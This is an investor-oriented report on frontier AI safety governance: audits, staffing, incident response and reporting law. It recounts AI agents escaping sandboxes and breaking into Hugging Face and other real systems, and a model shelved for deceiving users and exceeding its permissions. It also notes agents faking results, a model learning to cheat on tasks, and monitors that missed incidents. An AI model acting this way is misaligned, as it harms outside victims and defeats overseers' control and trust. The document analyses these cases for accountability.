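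AI developers fit this scheme badly. A safety researcher may build a filter and then advise on whether it makes a model safe enough to release, in which case nobody has challenged the researcher's judgement. OpenAI's advisory group is meant to advise and challenge, but its members are company leaders whose own teams may be building the product. These leaders probably understand the model better than a separate risk department would, but relying on them leaves more of the independent checking to internal audit, if the company has one.

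The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for a similar division. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined to sign when the code came out. Under Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, signatories assign four duties. Someone, usually a board committee, must oversee how severe risks are managed; senior executives must own the risks; others must support and monitor the work; and someone must provide assurance by checking that the whole process is adequate.

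The code also asks the company's top management to ensure these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the level of risk. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Signing the code only states a policy, but a signatory should be able to tell an investor within a day who is responsible for each of the four duties. A vague answer about assurance may mean that the company hasn't clearly assigned that duty.

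### What internal auditors would do

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) starts from the code's assurance duty and sets out a detailed design for such a function. The code requires the results of assurance checks to go to the board or an equivalent body, but lets the company decide who carries them out. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Most covered particular models or ordinary information security.

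Internal auditors could examine three things, with different costs and shelf lives.

| Subject of the audit | Example | Cost | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do | High | Fast |
| The systems around it | Whether the response team can contain an incident in live conditions | Medium | At a medium pace |
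| Governance | Whether the right people decided on a release with the right information | Low | Slowly |

Governance audits are the cheapest because auditors mostly interview people and read documents, but they are also the easiest to fool. Before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had risk registers and written incident procedures, but its staff had not fixed a known software flaw. An auditor who checked only the registers would have passed the company.

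An audit of the path from warning to decision could be simple. The auditor picks a dozen worrying test results from the past year and notes, for each one, when staff got the result, who saw it, what they recommended, who decided and when the model went on sale. At the imaginary company whose committee read in April about a model released in March, the audit would expose the problem in an afternoon. The auditor should choose the results directly from the testing system, because a list supplied by managers might leave out results that never led to a decision.

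Staff cannot always do this checking themselves. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, an AI newsletter, in 2025 that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. Internal audit exists to find out such things. The account is one person's, and OpenAI has since changed many of its procedures.

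The head of internal audit normally proposes a yearly plan, the board approves it, and the findings go to the board or its audit committee. Auditors should work apart from the product and safety teams, and their pay should not depend on launches. They need access to staff interviews, incident records, test results, system logs and sometimes the code to do the job well. Each kind of access improves the audit but creates another way for secrets to leak.

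Few people know both auditing and frontier AI. A developer could move a safety researcher into audit, but the researcher might then have to check controls they had helped design, so the company would need a waiting period. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. This limits how many people see the most sensitive material. An outside firm could start faster, and the British bank Monzo used one before building its own team. But an outside firm would need broad access to secrets and might also be selling the company advice.

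Speed may be the hardest problem. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so about three releases would happen between audits. Auditors can add a quick review after an incident, but even that takes six to eight weeks. Annual audits suit governance, which changes slowly, and automated checks may have to cover whatever changes faster.

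Internal auditors also remain employees. If the founders control the company, auditors may hesitate to write down that managers ignored a warning. They can report it to the board, but they cannot make the directors care. They also cannot settle whether a model is dangerous when the experts disagree. An audit can show that the company followed its process, and a good one can show that the process had no effect on a decision.

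### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was too deceptive, and it went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

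Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it did only the tasks it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately. These faults are worse together, because users will find it hard to correct a model that oversteps and then misreports what it did.

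This kind of evidence belongs near the top of the earlier ranking. The company had a launch date for the model, which was to run both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Bad news about the model evidently reached people who could stop the launch, and they stopped it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company a fair amount of credit for this, though he thinks a private company should not make such a decision.

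The halt may have cost OpenAI little. Customers could go on paying for the existing models, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay to its best product may have lasted only weeks. The public account of the test results also comes from OpenAI. In the earlier example, a costly halt had a likelihood ratio of 8. An investor who gave this halt a ratio of 4 would raise their belief in the company's capacity from 30 per cent to about 63 per cent, which is still a larger change than any committee or charter would justify.

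Comparison with the previous model is also a weak standard on its own. A new model might overstep no more often and still be more dangerous, because it is better at hacking and can do more harm each time. An investor would learn more from knowing what score OpenAI would have considered acceptable, and whether it decided this before seeing the results.

### Weaker promises to pause

While OpenAI was stopping a launch, the industry's written promises were getting weaker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for stronger action against AI risk, and several reviewers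 share its concerns, but anyone can check the changes by comparing old and new versions of the companies' documents.

The earlier promises were blunt. In the framework that METR included in its 2025 comparison, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), it changed its framework so that it might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

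OpenAI's main argument for the new version was that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. On this view, it makes little sense to ban models above a certain level of ability if the right protections can make them safe to use. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the update as a sharper focus on the most serious risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. OpenAI also promised that if it relaxed its requirements because of a rival, it would first confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly what it was doing, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

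Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developer sets the pace. Google DeepMind had argued in an earlier version of its framework that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted comparable ones. The argument has some force, because withholding a model prevents little extra harm if another developer already sells one with the same dangerous ability.

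It is weaker than it looks, though, because some company has to release such a model first, and that company cannot point to a rival. These clauses therefore still bind the leading developer and free only those behind it. They also rely on each company to judge honestly whether a rival's model is comparable, when the company badly wants the answer to be yes. The exception would do the most damage if several developers were roughly level and each believed that another had gone first.

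OpenAI's record since then shows that the wording of a pledge does not reliably predict conduct. The company loosened its promise in 2025, then paused training in August 2026 and shelved a model in September. A written pledge still matters, because staff can quote it to their managers and California can now enforce it, though the prospect of enforcement may also lead companies to promise less. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its framework again in August 2026. Investors can compare the new conditions for stopping with what the company did voluntarily that summer.

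### Counting the people who do the work

Every step from test to decision depends on people with enough time, skill and computing power. Developers seldom publish the size of their safety teams, so most public figures come from job advertisements, leaks and former staff. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former researcher said that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16.

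Safety headcounts are hard to compare because companies define safety differently. One company may count people who remove offensive content, while another counts only researchers who study loss of control. A rising headcount can also hide a loss of experience. If a team of 20 loses ten people and hires 30, it doubles in size, but three-quarters of its members are new and may never have worked on a difficult release.

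A safety team's turnover is best compared with turnover in the rest of the company, and in a small team it can vary a lot by chance. Suppose 15 per cent of all staff leave in a normal year. A safety team of 20 with the same rate would lose three people a year on average, but by chance alone it would lose six or more in about one year in fifteen. Journalists would probably write only about that year.

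Vacancies are easier to interpret, because a post is either filled or empty. In mid-2024 OpenAI moved its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to other work. Two executives took over, but one later left and the other moved to recruiting. By December 2025 the company was advertising for a permanent head, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At Silicon Valley Bank, the top risk post was vacant for most of a year. OpenAI went longer without a dedicated head of preparedness, though senior people covered the work for at least part of that time.

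The advertisement offered a base salary of $550,000 plus shares. As with the banks' risk officers, the useful comparison is with other executives' pay. If the people who build and sell models earn several times as much, the salary suggests a fairly junior post. The job title doesn't show rank either, since a "head of safety" could be someone who meets the chief executive every week or someone three levels down.

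Reorganisations are the hardest to judge. Dataconomy reported that in February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its mission alignment team, moved its six or seven members to other groups and called the change routine. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that the research leaders for cyber, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the change would bring "deeper integration" between safety and model development, CTech reported.

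Brockman could be right, because safety staff who sit with the engineers hear about problems earlier than a separate team that gets a finished model. But they may find it harder to object when their own manager is responsible for the launch date. An outsider can tell these two outcomes apart by asking who sets the safety staff's pay and whether they still report problems to someone outside the product team.

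OpenAI's head of ethics and its previous head of safety systems also left in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The departures did not stop the company from acting on a bad result. Jain was in the safety post by mid-August, and about six weeks later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI may have lost knowledge that it will need in a harder case.

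### Computing power and AI colleagues

Safety researchers need enough computing power to do their work. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said it had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported that month that it had never received anything close to the promised share, citing several people familiar with the team.

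In August 2026 OpenAI gave another figure of about 20 per cent, this time for the computing power it uses to monitor its models. This is a share of the computing power used to run the monitored models, not of the company's total. If those models used a tenth of the total, monitoring would take only about 2 per cent of it. Monitoring still uses a lot of computing power, and a company that does it has shown more than one that only announces a budget, but the figure doesn't measure how much is left for safety research.

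Headcount and budgets will become harder to interpret as models take over more of the work. OpenAI expects AI models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A team of 30 people with good AI assistants may do more testing than 300 could without them, so a fall in staff numbers would not necessarily be a bad sign. The number of tests will also be a poor measure, because a model can produce thousands of reports that no one reads.

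The main danger is that the assistants and the people who rely on them miss the same things. If an AI monitor flags suspicious sessions and staff read only those, they will never discover what the monitor missed, so they also need to read some of the unflagged sessions. If they read 300 of these at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the unflagged sessions were bad. If there were 100,000 unflagged sessions, nearly 1,000 could still be bad. A monitor built from the same model it monitors may have the same blind spots, so a company should also compare its results with those of a monitor built from a different model.

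Authority to delay is the most important staffing measure, but no company publishes figures on it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives some staff this authority over activity inside the company. To assess it for releases, investors would need to know how often safety staff asked for more time in the past year, how often they got it and how long the delays lasted. If staff never asked, either they had no concerns or they had learned that asking was pointless.

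### Speaking up and getting fired

Even the best-staffed safety team is of little use if its members don't raise their concerns. When a company punishes people for reporting unwelcome news, junior staff are the first to stop reporting it. Managers are least likely to notice silence at that level, and the board may assume that nothing is wrong.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). About three weeks later it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gave both sides' accounts. The company said an investigation had found that the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information,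 and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was part of the job, and that the company had objected to the way it was done. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged people inside the company from openly disagreeing about safety.

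Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has to protect secrets, and details of a safeguard could help an attacker, so even an excellent safety researcher might deserve dismissal for sharing the wrong file. The written policy, the messages to METR and how the company treated staff who broke the same rule for commercial reasons would show whether this was such a case, but none of that is public. Whatever the company's motives, colleagues who cannot tell which conversation got the three fired will probably have fewer conversations with evaluators.

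In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which includes protocols for employees' discussions with outside assessors and for resolving disputes. These may help, because clear rules protect both sides as long as staff trust them. An anonymous survey asking safety staff whether they would tell an assessor something embarrassing would be a good test of that trust, especially if the company had run the same survey before October.

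California's SB 53 protects some of these conversations. It bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The protection does not extend to reports to newspapers, and the act does not list outside evaluators such as METR. Engineers outside safety may have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

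SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Anthropic's promised channel for anonymous reports is therefore partly a legal requirement, and should not raise an investor's opinion of the company much. Evidence that staff use the channel would be more informative. If a company with thousands of staff receives no reports in a year, it is more likely that staff distrust the channel than that they have nothing to report.

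### What a resignation tells an investor

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

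Coxon's main complaint is about whether companies should be building such systems the way they are. Someone could make the same complaint about a developer that detects every risk promptly and follows every rule. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but stayed and judged current models low-risk. Two people with similar fears can therefore make opposite choices, and Coxon's departure alone is weak evidence about how well Anthropic handles a bad test result.

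Robinson's complaint bears more directly on institutional capacity. Whoever leads the writing of safety reports sees which results arrive late, who asks for softer wording and which questions go unanswered. But "broken" is a general word, and a frustrated employee might use it about a company whose process worked but produced decisions they disliked. A dated example of a skipped test or an ignored recommendation would be much stronger evidence, because someone with access could check it.

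Leike's complaint in 2024 came close to this standard. It concerned computing power that OpenAI had promised in a stated amount, and other people with knowledge of the team gave Fortune a similar account. His departure therefore pointed to a weakness at the time, whatever one thinks of his views on AI. It is less informative about the company in 2026, which has different safety leaders and now spends heavily on monitoring.

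Outside pressure can also make departures less informative. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Someone who followed that advice would be leaving over a view of the whole industry, so a cluster of resignations that month might be weak evidence about any one employer. But if several people left the same team and independently described the same blocked test, their shared explanation would be hard to dismiss.

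A quiet exit doesn't prove that all is well, either. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it released former employees from the terms after the press reported them. A count of public complaints before then would have left out people who were unwilling to risk a large part of their savings.

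## Detecting and responding to incidents

When a warning doesn't reach a company's senior leaders, an incident can follow. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, though it should not have been able to do either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages. Six days later, agents were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

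Incident response has six stages, and a prepared company can show an outsider something for each of them before anything goes wrong.

| Stage | What staff do | What a prepared company can show |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that something is wrong | A named person on call at every hour |
| Contain | Stop the harm from spreading | Written authority for that person to suspend a model |
| Establish the cause | Work out what happened and why | Searchable logs of what each model did |
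| Notify | Tell the victims and the authorities | A contact list that someone has checked recently |
| Repair | Close the weakness | A dated list of completed fixes |
| Learn | Change how the company works and test the change | A drill report with times and failures |

Two incidents that came to light in July 2026 are more informative than this paperwork.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with the usual safeguards off to capture their full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They got out of the sandbox, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41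 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff trace odd network activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
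| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents first get data out of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the intruder out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a disclosure without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
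| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report and planned changes |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the break-in, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts and links related ones. But it could have noticed sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, says that several security tools had raised signals during the attack and nobody had put them together. Most of the break-in happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

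OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account, on 21 July, that its own security team had discovered the activity. This was only partly true of the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network, a separate chain of events. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days before the alert, but as a customer worried about its own data. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have learned what they had done only when Hugging Face traced them. Hugging Face could perhaps have done so, since it had found an OpenAI address during its investigation.

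In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained control of a machine outside their sandbox. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards, a team paged at 12:03 would normally have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

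### Claude models in other organisations' systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The tests ran in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

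In the most serious case, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target in four runs of the same test. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, before the library's automatic checks removed it. In the third, the model worked out that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from points in the same session, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

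| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems, and Anthropic does not notice |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic announced in July |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all hacking tests |
| 24 July | Staff identify the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the victims, but cannot reach one of them |
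| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August | Staff find the January incident while gathering records for METR |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its changes |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and revises its explanation |

Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out, so its disclosure is fairly strong evidence of candour. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face had already made the incident public and was looking for the culprit. Anthropic looks worse on detection, because its staff found nothing until a competitor's bad news prompted them to look.

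### Three measures of speed

Time to detect runs from the start of the harmful activity until someone responsible recognises it. Time to contain runs from detection until staff stop the activity. Time to notify runs from the moment a company knows whom it has harmed until it tells them.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic, July disclosures | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | About 8 days | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incident | Under 2.5 days |
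| Time to contain | 5.5 hours to begin stopping the tests | Same day, though the attacks were long over | Within the same 2.5 days |
| Time to notify | Same day | 3 days for the two victims it could reach | About 3 days to a public notice |

Hugging Face has not said what hour it recognised the attack, so its first two figures are upper limits. Both run from the agents' first success on 11 July to their last action on 13 July. Anthropic took six to eight months to detect the January incident. This figure is a range because Anthropic gave only the month.

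OpenAI's figure of eight days is counted from when agents first got data out of Hugging Face. Counted from 26 May, when they first reached the internet through a flaw in OpenAI's systems, detection took nearly 54 days. But if OpenAI detected the problem when the team noticed it in late May, detection was almost immediate and containment took almost eight weeks. A company could honestly report any of these, so a "time to detect" is of little use unless the company says which two events it measured between.

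The containment figure also makes OpenAI's response look better than it was. By 23 July the company had reported that all work with the family of models responsible was shut down, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. Written authority to suspend a model does not help much without a complete list of where the model is running.

### Finding the cause and repairing it

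The repair on 5 July failed within three days. OpenAI's responders rebuilt the service the agents had taken over, removed exposed credentials and blocked the known weakness. The tests resumed, and the agents found another way out. The responders had treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software, but their repair did not change the models' strong tendency to look for ways around obstacles.

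Anthropic also revised its first explanation. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' behaviour, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It had re-run Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly behaved the same way until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

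The correction matters because a setup error calls for a better-sealed test environment, while a reckless model also needs different training. Anthropic could make the correction only because it had kept detailed logs and went back to them. The company also tested a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

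A company's list of fixes can include some that are unfinished. The "Changes made" section of OpenAI's technical report includes a tool for halting tests across the company, which OpenAI is still developing. The report also says OpenAI is adding rules for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan. These rules cover who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it, which are the decisions that went wrong in June and July.

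Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes more finished work. The company deployed a monitor that blocks an attempted escape and alerts a person, and required outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed. In April it had begun a company-wide security effort, and about 150 product engineers moved to security and related work. The company admits that this effort left a gap in its checks on tests, because it mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests were over.

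### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI does not explain in its August accounts why the late-May observation went no further, or what the on-call staff knew on 27 June when they advised letting the test continue. The company says it is still reviewing how its processes affected the response.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. It concentrates on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and does not examine how OpenAI's staff responded. The public therefore has independent evidence about the models, but relies mostly on the company's own account of its capacity to handle them.

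Casar (2026), a member of Congress, listed the questions Anthropic had left unanswered in an exchange of letters: how many times in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised environment, when staff must escalate an incident to leadership, and whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. The last question is the most useful for judging capacity. If nobody looked at the traffic, the company had no way to notice anything unusual in it, and if somebody looked and said nothing, it had the same problem as OpenAI. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information.

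### What companies must report, and when

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
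- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The July incidents may not have met this definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's catastrophic threshold, so only the fourth kind of incident could plausibly apply. OpenAI's agents got around their controls during a test designed to measure hacking, not escape. Lawyers could still dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much catastrophic risk the episode revealed. The case for reporting Anthropic's incidents is weaker, because the connection was already open and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything.

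From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Amendments in 2026 brought its definition of an incident close to California's, so companies will probably not have to report many more events.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for an initial report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The five-day category fits the July incidents best. If it applies, OpenAI's report would have been due by 25 July and Anthropic's by 29 July. Investors can ask both companies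 whether they filed one.

These reports go to governments, and none of the three sets of rules includes a deadline for notifying an organisation whose systems a model has broken into. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may set one. California exempts individual reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymous annual summaries, so investors will learn little about a particular company from them.

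All these deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of an incident. For the January break-in, no deadline could start until August, when Anthropic learned of it. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report nothing and still comply with the law.

### Why a low count may mean blindness

On 20 July 2026, Anthropic's public record contained none of these break-ins. By September it contained four, all of which had happened before the company stopped its tests on 23 July. The count rose because the company had begun to look for them, but an investor who compared the two counts would have thought that the company was getting worse.

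Suppose one developer has 40 incidents in a year and finds 10 per cent of them, while another has 10 incidents and finds 80 per cent. If both disclose everything they find, the first reports four and the second reports eight, so the second looks twice as dangerous even though it had a quarter as many incidents.

Outside testing also raises the number of recorded incidents. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. A developer that gave outsiders no access would not have had that incident on its record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The list is useful for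 learning how models fail, but investors can't use it to rank the companies, because those that search and publish most will account for most of the incidents.

To interpret a count of incidents, an investor needs to know how thoroughly the company searched. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of records that turned out to involve internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated screen flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

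This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it is not conclusive. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about once in sixteen attempts. Staff also knew about those four when they designed the search, which made them easier to find. Because Claude did the reviewing, the same reasoning that led Anthropic's monitor to the wrong conclusion may also have caused errors in the review.

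A company can measure more directly what share of incidents it misses by planting harmless imitation incidents and counting how many its monitors catch. If they catch eight out of ten, and the company found eight real incidents that year, the best estimate of the true number is ten. With only ten planted incidents, though, the real detection rate could plausibly be from about 44 to 97 per cent, so the true number could be as high as 18. It is also hard to make the imitations resemble incidents that staff have not yet thought of, as they must.

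### Near misses and drills

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI had at least three in the weeks before the break-in: the messages and internet access in late May, the alert on 27 June, and the takeover of an internal service, which staff discovered on 5 July. Different people handled them, and no one with the power to stop the tests seems to have seen all three as one pattern. A shared log of what happened, who decided what to do and what changed afterwards would have made the pattern easier to see.

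The number of near misses means little, for the same reason that the number of incidents does. It is more useful to know how many the company's own staff found, how many led to a completed fix, and how many repeated an earlier one. A repeat after a supposed fix is a bad sign, and OpenAI had one within three days.

Anthropic has published some records of this kind. In February 2026 its staff saw signs that a model in training was learning to cheat on its tasks, and they discarded three days of training to remove the behaviour. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Anthropic lost time by responding this way, which makes these responses better evidence than a policy. But it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so a near-miss log should include the warnings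 that staff dismissed.

A drill tests the stages that a company has not yet had to use in a real incident. On a Sunday night, without warning, a tester could make a model contact a forbidden address that the company secretly owns. Observers would record when the alert arrived, when someone answered it, and whether that person could suspend the model without waking an executive. They would also call the numbers on the contact list. The drill would produce all three measures of speed without harming anyone, and the company could repeat it after making changes to see whether the times improved.

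Drills can also expose problems that planners would not foresee. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, it first turned to leading commercial AI models. Their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. According to noze, Claude was one of these models. In the middle of the emergency, Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident.

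## Scorecards, embedded evaluators and audits

A company decides which incidents to look for, which drills to run and how much to publish about either. Outside checks can make investors less dependent on the company's word. Researchers grade its published documents, nonprofits send staff to work inside it, and auditors compare its records with its promises. Each check uses different evidence, so a company can do well on one and badly on another.

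### Grading companies from documents

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. For each company, seven volunteer reviewers, most of them academics, read public documents, news reports and any answers the company gave to an optional survey. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators and gave the company a letter grade in each area. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades.

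*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is narrower. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, relied only on the text of twelve safety frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Five companies appear in both studies.

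| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall (0 to 4.3) | Its governance grade | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Their governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 20% | 11% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 16% | 16% |

The other four companies in the institute's index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) got a D− or an F for governance. In the SaferAI study, the median governance score was 20 per cent and the lowest was Cohere's 7 per cent. Microsoft and Amazon, which the institute did not grade, scored 24 and 22 per cent.

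The two groups' overall scores for the five companies have a correlation of about 0.87, far higher than most of the correlations Daines and colleagues found between commercial governance ratings. But five companies is a very small sample, and both groups rely heavily on what companies write about themselves, so both may give a company credit for a process that its framework describes but nobody follows.

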